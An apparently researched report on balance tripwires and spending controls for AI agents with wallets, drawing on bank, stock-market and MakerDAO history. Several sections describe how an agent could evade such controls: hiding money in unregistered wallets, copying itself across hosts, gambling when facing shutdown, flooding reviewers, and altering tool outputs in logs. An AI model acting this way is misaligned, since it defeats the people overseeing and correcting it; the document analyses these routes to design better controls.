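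In July 2023 the SEC (2023) removed money market funds' power to block withdrawals and ended the link between their fees and their liquid assets. K&L Gates' *Out With the Old in With the New* (2023) explains that institutional prime funds must now normally charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a day. People who leave during a rush now pay the fee, whereas under the old rule those who stayed risked being charged or blocked when they later tried to withdraw.

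An agent that holds customers' deposits could face a run of the same kind. Suppose it has $500 in a public wallet, owes four customers deposits of $120 each, and will have all its payments frozen if its balance falls below $400. The first customer to withdraw gets $120, which leaves $380 and triggers the freeze. The other three have to wait, so a floor meant to keep money in reserve for customers would give any customer watching the wallet a reason to withdraw early.

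### Do circuit breakers attract the prices they are meant to stop?

A circuit breaker stops trading across a whole market when prices have moved too far. A trader who planned to sell this afternoon but sees that trading may stop within minutes has a reason to sell now. Selling early pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Unlike the self-confirming price triggers in contingent capital, it doesn't require the halt to change what a share is worth.

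On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% threshold at 1:33. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., and DW reports that the second halt came one minute after trading resumed. By then, Shanghai shares had fallen 12% since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute. The Chinese regulator suspended the breaker that evening, saying it had amplified the market's swings. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that the regulator did not consider the breaker the main cause of the fall.

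Several studies of those days found a magnet effect. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, found in more than 30 million observations of individual shares that prices tended to fall further as the index approached a threshold. The effect was stronger before the all-day halt than before the 15-minute one. Li, Hou and Zhang (2021), in *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market*, found a similar downward pull on Shanghai shares and the index.

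In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues found a more mixed result for contracts on the index. Near the threshold, prices became no more likely to fall and ordinary volatility did not rise, but sudden jumps too large for ordinary volatility to explain became more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of offers to trade with them stayed about the same. The researchers found no such increase in jumps in an earlier period without the breaker, when the index also moved far enough to have tripped it. This helps separate the breaker's effect from panic, though all the Chinese evidence comes from two bad days.

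Results from other markets differ. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short halts on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as a halt approached. American exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back beforehand. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) studied nine halts in six countries that month. Prices moved faster just before most halts, but trading volume usually fell, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to sell.

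The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) also found no support for a magnet effect in the American halts. Its members were exchanges and trading firms judging their own system. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was hardly any approach to the line to study. What happened after trading resumed is more informative, and the report's history of earlier breakers makes a comparison possible:

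| | First line | Second line | After the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% fall, 30 minutes | about 7% fall, rest of the day | Second line reached 24 minutes after trading resumed |
| China, January 2016 | 5% move, 15 minutes | 7% move, rest of the day | Second line reached after about 6 minutes, then after 1 |
| US, March 2020 | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, 15 minutes | Second line not reached on any of four days |

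Prices quickly reached the second line when it was close and would end trading for the day, but never reached it when it was further away and would bring only a short pause. Three episodes can't prove that the design made the difference, because the news and the traders differed too. But the pattern fits Xiang and Lu's finding about the all-day halt, and SEC staff drew much the same lesson from the 1997 halts in a September 1998 report. The working group reached no conclusion about the American all-day halt, which is triggered by a 20% fall, because prices have never come close to triggering it.

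A breaker may be worth having even if the magnet effect is real. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), volatility rises sharply near the threshold, but the breaker can still leave investors better off overall if much of the trading it stops is irrational speculation.

For an agent, the length of the restriction probably matters most. The agent's customers lose little by waiting out a 15-minute payment delay, but if a freeze lasts until an owner answers an email, they have good reason to withdraw before it starts.

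### When outsiders move the balance

Some traders deliberately push a price to a threshold. Chinese exchanges limit how far each share may rise in a day, and VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* reports that large investors as a group buy heavily on days when a share hits its limit. Their buying speeds the rise, and the price tends to fall back later.

An agent's balance is easier to move than a share price, because anyone can send tokens to an address on a public blockchain and the recipient can't refuse them. On 20 February 2026 a developer known as Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. ForkLog reports that strangers then created a token with the agent's name, directed its fees to the agent's wallet, and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

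A user of the social network X soon asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all of its LOBSTAR tokens, then worth about $250,000. According to ChainCatcher, it meant to send about 52,439 tokens, worth 4 SOL, but sent 52,439,283. A tool error had forced a restart, after which the agent recovered its personality from its logs but not an accurate record of its wallet. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the agent went on offering people smaller amounts.

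A balance tripwire would have worked badly here. Suppose the agent still had its original $50,000, and the rule counted every token at its market price. The gift would have tripped a $100,000 ceiling, although the agent had done nothing. The mistaken transfer would then have brought the balance back under the ceiling, so the agent's worst error would have ended the restriction. A $40,000 floor would never have tripped.

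Someone could also trip a ceiling deliberately. Suppose an agent holds $9,400 and a rule freezes its payments if it holds more than $10,000. A rival could trigger the freeze by sending it $601, and if the freeze brought the rival an extra $2,000 of profit, the attack would pay for itself three times over. The agent couldn't return the money because its payments would be frozen. If the agent held $4,000, the attack would cost $6,001, more than the rival would gain. But if the rule values every token at its market price, an attacker could trip the ceiling for almost nothing by creating a worthless token, trading a little of it at a high price and sending the agent a large amount.

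Pushing an agent below a floor takes more work, since the attacker has to get money out of the wallet. They could steal it or persuade the agent to hand it over with a sad story like the one about the uncle. A customer could also place a large order, wait for the agent to buy the stock, and cancel. A floor that trips after a theft protects the remaining money, but it also shuts down an honest business because it was robbed, which may be what a competitor wanted.

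### Gambling for resurrection

A floor can also make an agent behave worse. A business about to fail may take a bet that is bad on average, because it has nothing more to lose and its creditors would bear the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose an agent has $60 and owes its suppliers $100 tomorrow. If it can't pay in full, it will be shut down and the suppliers will share whatever is left. Someone offers it a bet that costs the whole $60 and pays $150 with a probability of 30%, and nothing otherwise. The expected payout is $45, so the bet loses $15 on average:

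| Average result | Keep the $60 | Take the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Left for the agent and its owner | $0 | $15 |
| Paid to suppliers | $60 | $30 |
| Total | $60 | $45 |

The agent gains because in the lucky case it keeps $50 after paying its debts, and in the unlucky case it is no worse off than if it had done nothing. The suppliers lose twice what the agent gains.

A floor above zero doesn't remove this incentive, and can create it sooner. Suppose an agent has $55, a permanent shutdown threshold of $50 and an unavoidable $10 bill due tonight. It will be shut down unless it gains $5. If the overseer checks the balance only at midnight, the agent can stake all $55 in the afternoon, including the $50 that the floor was supposed to preserve. If a policy engine checks each payment in advance, as in Wang's protocol, the agent can stake no more than $5. It might instead swap its dollars for a volatile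 token, which leaves its total balance unchanged at first. Wang's minimum would block this too, because it counts each type of token separately.

The standard example of gambling for resurrection is the American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. When interest rates rose around 1980, many came to owe more than their assets were worth. Regulators let them stay open, and savers had no reason to withdraw their money because deposits were insured. Some associations grew quickly and moved into much riskier property lending, and their failures greatly increased the cost of the rescue.

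But most troubled banks don't behave like this. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) found that distressed American banks generally slowed their lending, cut dividends and raised new capital in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. These results may be compatible, because the owners of a weak bank that can still recover have something to protect, while owners whose stake is already worthless do not. By that reasoning, the danger is greatest for agents that expect a permanent shutdown and see no ordinary way to avoid it.

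It is not yet known whether AI agents gamble in this way. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, most models broke a limit on risky investments once they could no longer reach their target within it. This looks similar, but the models faced a missed target rather than a shutdown. Automaton goes beyond creating an incentive by instructing agents in its critical tier, which are nearly out of money, to seek revenue from any source.

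### Frozen agents and unpaid bills

Freezing an agent's funds may harm people who had no part in triggering the freeze. Suppose an agent with a $300 floor has $290 and owes $200 on Friday for server time. It has enough money to pay, but the freeze makes it default. If the supplier is another agent with the same floor, $380 in funds and a $150 bill due that day, the $200 would have left it with $430 after paying the bill. Because the $200 doesn't arrive, paying the bill leaves it with $230, which triggers a second freeze.

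One answer is to set aside money for creditors and say in advance how they can claim it. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed standard called ARS, which sets out how to lock funds, file claims and trigger reimbursement when an agent fails. Its designers accept that the hard part will be estimating how likely agents are to fail, and so how much money to lock up.

The lending system MakerDAO shows what can happen when many automatic rules trip on the same day. Its users locked ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in accounts called vaults and borrowed Dai, a stablecoin meant to be worth a dollar. If the value of the ether in a vault fell below 150% of the debt, a program auctioned the ether to repay the loan and a 13% penalty, and returned the rest to the owner. This worked well for a single vault. For example, a vault with 10 ether and a debt of 1,000 Dai would trip the rule if ether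 fell below $150. If the auction raised $1,400, it would cover the debt and the $130 penalty, and the owner would get $270 back.

On 12 March 2020 the price of ether fell from $194 to $111. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* describes how a rush of transactions congested the network and sharply raised fees, which delayed updates to MakerDAO's price feed. The feed showed $166 when the real price was about $130. When it finally updated, the recorded price dropped by more than 20% at once, and many vaults hit their thresholds at the same time. Some owners had set up automatic safeguards to repay part of their loans, but the recorded price skipped the levels that would have triggered them.

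Bidders needed Dai to take part in the auctions. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts about four bidders across 4,447 auctions. One had technical trouble, one ran out of Dai, and two began bidding almost nothing, with many of those bids winning. CoinDesk cites an analysis in which 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations (37%) brought in effectively nothing, and puts the losses at $8.3 million. MakerDAO had earlier cut the time allowed for a rival bid from three days to 10 minutes, which gave other bidders little chance to respond.

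The liquidations also made repayment more expensive. Borrowers needed Dai to pay off their loans, and *While Stability Lasts* (2020) explains that their purchases used up the supply and raised the price for later buyers. A later revision of *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) puts the premium at about 10%. A borrower who owed 1,000 Dai therefore had to spend about $1,100 to repay it, when the ether behind the loan had already lost much of its value.

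MakerDAO was left about 5.4 million Dai short and covered the gap by selling new tokens, at the expense of existing holders. It did not compensate the vault owners, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). It made the auctions longer and later redesigned them. *StableSims* (2022) describes the new version, in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys, and bidders no longer have to tie up their own Dai.

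Tripwires on many agents could go off together and overwhelm the people who review the cases. Suppose 1,000 agents normally produce five trips a day, and two people can each review 20 cases a day. If a stablecoin that most of the agents hold loses a tenth of its value and 400 of them trip at once, the last agent waits 10 days for a review, and its bills go unpaid in the meantime. A faulty reading could cause the same backlog without any loss of money. The ironclad software treats a wallet it can't read as empty, so a network fault that affected every agent running it would put them all in the critical tier at the same time.

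## Which designs are harder to game?

A rule that checks one wallet at a known moment is far easier to dodge than one that continuously counts all of an agent's money. No published experiment compares tripwire designs on AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from banks, lenders and stock markets, or from arithmetic. Every improvement also has a drawback, usually for honest agents or the people who review them.

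| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average balance instead of a momentary one | Moving money away for the check | Slower response to a real change |
| Several small restrictions instead of a cliff | A large reward for staying just on the safe side | More rules, and a weak first response |
| All of one party's money instead of one wallet | Splitting money between wallets | Identity checks and less privacy |
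| Payment flows as well as the balance | Losses that the balance shows late | Delays to large honest purchases |
| Two conditions instead of one | False positives | More misses |
| Human review instead of shutdown | Harm to honest agents and their creditors | Staff time and hurried approvals |
| Enforcement by the wallet or host instead of the agent's code | An agent that edits or ignores the rule | Rigid rules |

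### What the rule measures

Averaging has the best evidence behind it. EU banks, which could report quarter-end figures, withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end more than banks that had to report averages. An agent needs a stricter average than a bank, though, because it can move money in seconds. It could empty a $2,000 wallet for one minute around midnight every night, and a rule that averaged midnight balances would record zero. Weighting each balance by how long the agent held it would give an average of $1,998.61.

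Using an average balance also protects against unwanted gifts. A rival who sends $601 to an agent with $9,400 trips a $10,000 ceiling at once. If the ceiling applied to a 30-day average, it would trip only on the thirtieth day, and the owner could return the money before then. The same delay would be dangerous for a floor, because a thief can empty a wallet long before a 30-day average falls far.

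Averaging doesn't limit spending that the rule fails to count. In Wang's protocol, a helper agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and each payment the helper makes also reduces what the parent may spend. A parent with a limit of $500 a day can create five helpers, and the group can still spend only $500 a day. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, goes further by requiring every agent in its market to have an identity tied to a verified owner. The tie extends to any agents it helps to create.

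The customer-service agents that Ma and colleagues tested usually overspent their shared limit through payments that were each small enough to pass, which shows why a combined count matters. But counting payments together can conflict with privacy. Wang's protocol can give every transaction a new address so that strangers can't link an agent's payments. The owner can still add up the total, but a host or regulator relying on the public record would struggle to do so until the agent gathered the money in its main account.

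Payment flows show some problems sooner than a balance does. A daily limit on outflows stops a fast theft while most of the money is still there. Lenders' experience gives moderate support for using flows, since balance-sheet covenants alone caught a smaller share of distressed firms. But honest spending is often uneven. A shop that normally pays out $60 a day will hit a $150 limit when it needs to buy $800 of stock before a holiday.

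### Small steps and circuit breakers

Whether small steps help depends on how much it costs to move money. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents had balances spread evenly up to $20,000, and exceeding $10,000 cost an agent $50. With a 5% transfer cost, 50 agents hid an average of $500 each. If ten steps of $5 replace the single $50 charge, one at every $1,000 from $10,000 upwards, moving money is worthwhile only for an agent less than $100 above a step. There are still 50 of these agents, but they hide an average of $50 each, so the total hidden falls from $25,000 to $2,500.

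If transfers cost 0.1%, the steps achieve nothing. Moving down a whole step costs an agent $1 and saves it $5, so all 500 agents above $10,000 still reduce their counted balances to $10,000. A small tax on transfers would help more, though honest agents would pay it too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest taxing dealings between agents to discourage spam. If a 1% tax also covered transfers between an agent's own wallets, the largest excess worth moving to avoid the original $50 cliff would drop from $50,000 to about $4,500.

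The same proposal includes tiered circuit breakers. Software would watch a market of agents for signs of trouble, such as a jump in the number of transactions or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or slow down particular agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. An overseer would analyze each halt, and full operation would resume once the overseer had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

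Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the monitoring details from the agents. An agent can't stop just short of a line if it doesn't know where the line is, though it could learn from a mild restriction that it has crossed one. Their framework is untested. The closest evidence is the contrast between the American and Chinese stock market halts, which tentatively favours placing the second line further from the first and having it trigger a less severe restriction.

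### One condition or two

Requiring two conditions reduces false positives but makes a rule easier to game. Take the 1,000 agents of which 10 are misbehaving, and suppose there are two independent tests, each of which trips for 70% of the misbehaving agents and 5% of the rest:

| Rule | True trips | False trips | Share of trips that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 7 | 49.5 | 12% |
| Both tests must trip | 4.9 | 2.5 | 66% |
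| Either test is enough | 9.1 | 96.5 | 9% |

An agent can avoid the stricter rule in the second row by defeating just one of the tests, but it has to defeat both if either test is enough to trigger the tripwire. The figures are also a best case for two conditions, because tests that use the same payment records will often make the same mistakes.

An overseer can use both rules. If either test trips, a person reviews the agent's records, and if both trip, the wallet stops payments to new recipients. The many false positives then take some time to review, but the payment block mostly affects agents that warrant it.

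### Review instead of shutdown

A review disrupts an honest agent less than a shutdown does, so it also gives the agent less reason to avoid triggering the tripwire. But reviewers get tired. In Wang's protocol, a payment that fails the automatic checks goes to the owner and expires after 30 minutes by default, so silence counts as refusal. Wang warns that an attacker could generate 50 requests in that time, one every 36 seconds, until the owner starts approving them without reading them. The protocol has no defence against this yet. Tomašev and colleagues think a very capable system might deliberately overwhelm its human reviewers.

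OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that this requirement won't last, because an agent that needs approval for everything is only a quicker way to check out. Alerting a person only after a tripwire fires takes much less of their attention.

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) designs such a system for agents that manage computer clusters. Each agent and each session has a budget for money, tool calls, AI model use and changes to the system. A circuit breaker hands the problem to a person when the agent repeatedly fails to fix the same thing, repeatedly requests forbidden actions, or makes a change that doesn't improve the fault it was meant to fix. Each approval covers one exact action and expires, so an agent can't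 use permission for a harmless action to take a different one. The circuit breaker's triggers could catch an agent that keeps repeating failed fixes long before its balance fell far, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well they work.

### Who enforces the limit

The agent's own code is the weakest place for a limit. Podala Narasimha's first principle is that every control should still work if an attacker has completely taken over the agent. This matters more for payments than for most actions. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) explains that blockchain payments are irreversible, so a limit has to act before the transaction is signed.

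An agent can evade a limit enforced by a separate program if that program relies on the agent's description of a payment. The agent could describe a payment as $20 and submit one for $2,000. In Wang's reference design, the program that holds the key reads the amount and recipient from the transaction itself and stores the spending totals where the agent can't edit them. A freeze still can't cancel a payment that the program has already signed.

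Relying on an agent's own records is dangerous. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR found agents altering what their tools had returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) recommends placing spending caps, approved recipients, time limits and the power to revoke access as close to the wallet as possible. Because a wallet can enforce numerical limits but can't assess whether a purchase is sensible, Gong leaves judgements, such as whether an approved supplier is suitable for a particular job, to separate software that can pass doubtful cases to a person. Gong accepts that rules written into a blockchain can be rigid, expensive and too public for a company's private policies.

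### Limits on payments, not on plans

The wallets announced by Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, show how much current controls leave out. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) describes three limits for each agent: an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum payment. A person can review unexpectedly fast spending and raise the limit if it was intentional. At launch, customers could reserve a wallet name but couldn't yet make payments.

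InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* criticises these controls as a budget rather than a policy. Each limit applies to the current payment, while many useful rules concern how payments relate to one another. A company might want to stop an agent from paying two suppliers for the same thing within an hour, or require approval before the first purchase from any new merchant. InfoQ finds the same gap in other providers' wallets. An allowance is a running total, so it does account for earlier payments, but it can't detect that the agent has bought the same report twice.

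Even the running total can fail if an agent makes several payments at once. Suppose $100 remains and the agent requests three payments of $40 at the same moment. If the wallet checks all three before subtracting any, each one passes and the agent spends $120. InfoQ notes that Cloudflare hasn't published how its allowance handles this. Wang's protocol avoids this by checking and reserving the money in a single step, so the third payment fails.

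Wang's protocol is still weak against harmful sequences of requests. It can require a review of an agent's first payment under a policy, but not of the first payment to each new merchant. About 50 of the 1,000 unauthorised requests in Wang's planned test would each pass all eight checks. These requests are harmful only in combination, as when a rapid series of small payments uses up the day's allowance within minutes.

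Wagman, who has founded an AI company, makes the broader complaint that a spending limit specifies how much an agent may spend but not what for. An agent with a $5,000 holiday budget might book non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The purchase would be within the limit, and the airline would have delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman wants the user's instructions to include conditions, such as requiring the agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable.

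### A worked design

Suppose an owner gives an agent a $1,000 allowance to run a small online shop. On a normal day it takes in $60 and pays out $60. The wallet enforces two limits:

- the agent may pay out no more than $150 in any 24 hours;
- its average balance over the past 30 days, across every wallet the owner has registered, may not exceed $1,500.

If the agent reaches either limit, the wallet alerts a person. Until that person decides what to do, the agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to $60 a day, which is enough to keep its server running. For simplicity, suppose the balance changes once a day and was $1,000 throughout the previous month.

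| What happens | Daily income | Daily payments | Outflow limit | Averaged ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest good month | $120 | $80 | No trip | Trips on day 27 |
| Sudden theft | $60 | As much as the thief can get | Trips within minutes | No trip |
| Patient theft | $60 | $140 | No trip | No trip |
| Slow accumulation in the wallet | $90 | $60 | No trip | Trips on day 32 |
| Slow accumulation in a hidden wallet | $90 | $90 | No trip | No trip |

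In the good month, the balance grows by $40 a day. A ceiling on the momentary balance would have tripped on day 13, so averaging gives the honest agent two more weeks. By day 27 the agent holds $2,080. The reviewer sees that the sales are real and moves $1,000 to the owner. The reviewer must also restart the average, because otherwise it would be $1,508 the next day, even though the wallet would hold only $1,120. An owner who withdraws profits every two weeks could avoid the false positive.

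A thief who tricks the agent into paying as fast as possible gets at most $150. The next request trips the limit, after which the wallet pays only approved suppliers. The thief isn't one, so the loss stays at $150 even if nobody responds all weekend. If the wallet enforced only the daily limit and didn't restrict recipients after the trip, the thief would have taken $450 by the time a reviewer responded 60 hours later.

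A thief who steals slowly can take much more. Suppose the agent pays $80 a day for a service that doesn't exist, on top of its usual $60. Its spending never reaches the outflow limit, and a ceiling doesn't trip when the balance falls. After 12 days the thief has $960 and the agent has $40. A third rule that required a review if the agent lost more than $300 in a week would trip on day four, after the thief had taken $320. It would also trip when the agent made a large stock purchase, unless the rule counted the value of the stock.

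The accumulating agent is saving to rent another machine and start a copy of itself. Its balance grows more slowly than the honest shop's, so it trips the ceiling five days after the shop does, when it holds $1,960. The reviewer can't tell the two agents apart by their balances and has to find out what the agent plans to do with the money, perhaps from its logs or its requests to hosting companies. A reviewer who checks only whether the income is genuine will let the agent pass.

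If the agent instead sends its extra $30 a day to a hidden wallet, the registered balance stays at $1,000 and its payments stay well below $150. After 100 days it has $3,000 that the rule doesn't count. Requiring approval for each new recipient would let the owner ask what the $30 is for, but the agent could disguise it as a fee for data.

### Money and machines out of reach

No choice in the first table solves this last problem, because a balance rule works only if somebody can access the agent's money and hosting. Podala Narasimha's emergency stop cancels the agent's identity, which is enough because all of the agent's actions have to pass through channels that check that identity. Tomašev and colleagues rely on a controlled market that agents must register to enter. Neither system covers an agent that runs on its own rented machine with its own key.

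Copying makes a balance ceiling easier to evade. Five copies of an agent with $1,200 each hold $6,000 in total, but none exceeds a $1,500 ceiling. If each copy runs with a different host and keeps its own key, an overseer who finds one and shuts it down still leaves four copies running with $4,800. A stablecoin's issuer could freeze the tokens at any addresses it identified, but the copies could switch to a currency with no issuer.

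A ceiling is most likely to work before the agent first copies itself, while a single wallet provider or host can still stop it. After that, only the businesses the copies depend on can restrain them. For example, hosts could refuse customers without a verified owner. This would make replicating harder, but the copies would need only a few hosts that didn't check.

### When the wallet can't cover the harm

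An agent may do more harm than it can pay for, even if its overseer can easily stop it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms in this position. A party that can't fully pay the damages it legally owes is judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to be careful because any harm beyond what it can pay for costs it nothing.

Suppose a company owns nothing except an agent with $1,000. The agent has a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of harm, and a $300 safety check would cut that to 5%. The check is worth buying for society, because it prevents an average of $500 of harm. For the company it is worthwhile only if

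$$\Delta p \times \min(A, H) > x$$

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of harm, A is what the company owns, H is the harm and x is the cost of the check. With $1,000 at stake, the check saves the company an average of $50, so it doesn't buy it. It would need more than $6,000 at stake before the check paid for itself.

Companies could be required to hold a minimum amount of assets or to carry liability insurance, two remedies that *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares. A company that had to put up $7,000 would buy the check, but the asset requirement would exclude a company with only $1,000, even if its agent did more good than harm.

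Insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. A fair premium for full cover would be $1,000 without the $300 check and $500 with it, so buying the check would save the company money. If the insurer can't tell whether the company bought the check, it charges the same premium either way, and the company has no reason to buy it. Insurance may then be worse than requiring the company to hold assets.

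A floor on an agent's balance is a weak form of minimum asset requirement, because the reserve stays in the wallet, where somebody can steal it or the agent can gamble with it. A locked deposit keeps the money outside the wallet. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring an agent to post such a deposit before it accepts a high-consequence task, and to forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malicious or negligent behaviour.

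Hua and colleagues built a deposit system that runs on Base. The company that provides the agent promises to follow certain rules, such as paying only merchants on an approved list, and locks up money to back the promise. Software records the agent's actions and regularly publishes a digital fingerprint of the record, so that anyone can detect later changes. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to supply the record to an independent verifier. If the record shows a violation, doesn't match its fingerprint or never arrives, the user gets paid. Otherwise the provider keeps the user's bond.

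A promise can cover a sequence of payments, for example by limiting the total spent or the number of repeated actions, because the verifier checks the whole session. It can't cover a vague instruction such as not wasting money. The check also depends on the provider recording the agent's actions faithfully, and it doesn't cover work handed to another agent that doesn't run the recording software.

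In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and other security information as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. If a provider gained $100 by breaking a promise and users always filed a claim, the payout would have to exceed $157 at the lower detection rate, or $125 at the higher one, for the provider to lose money on average.

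The false positive rate was about 7%, so users have a small chance of winning a claim against an honest agent. With a payout of 0.1 ether, users could profit by filing claims at random unless the bond was more than about 0.007 ether. The deposit can also run out. In Hua and colleagues' example, a deposit of 1 ether would cover ten payouts of 0.1 ether, and the eleventh user would have to wait for the provider to add money.

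Still, a deposit may offer customers more than they get now. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A customer who paid $500 a month could normally recover at most $6,000.

*Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers have started to sell policies for AI, but warns that insurance can make companies careless unless their liability depends on checks of what the agent may do. Pricing is another obstacle. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that earlier proposals for sharing these risks don't explain how to estimate losses from an agent's behaviour. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends making the human creator or operator liable at first, then moving gradually towards insurance and deposits.

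*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed case for compulsory insurance, but for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, not for small agents. The insurance would cover only catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer with the knowledge and incentive to monitor the developers, who would ideally own it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund the research. Trout also finds that insurers have much less scope to reduce small risks and harm to a company's own customers, because competition already gives companies some reason to be careful. By that reasoning, compulsory insurance would probably do little to make the $1,000 shop safer for its customers, but a locked deposit would at least give them money to claim.
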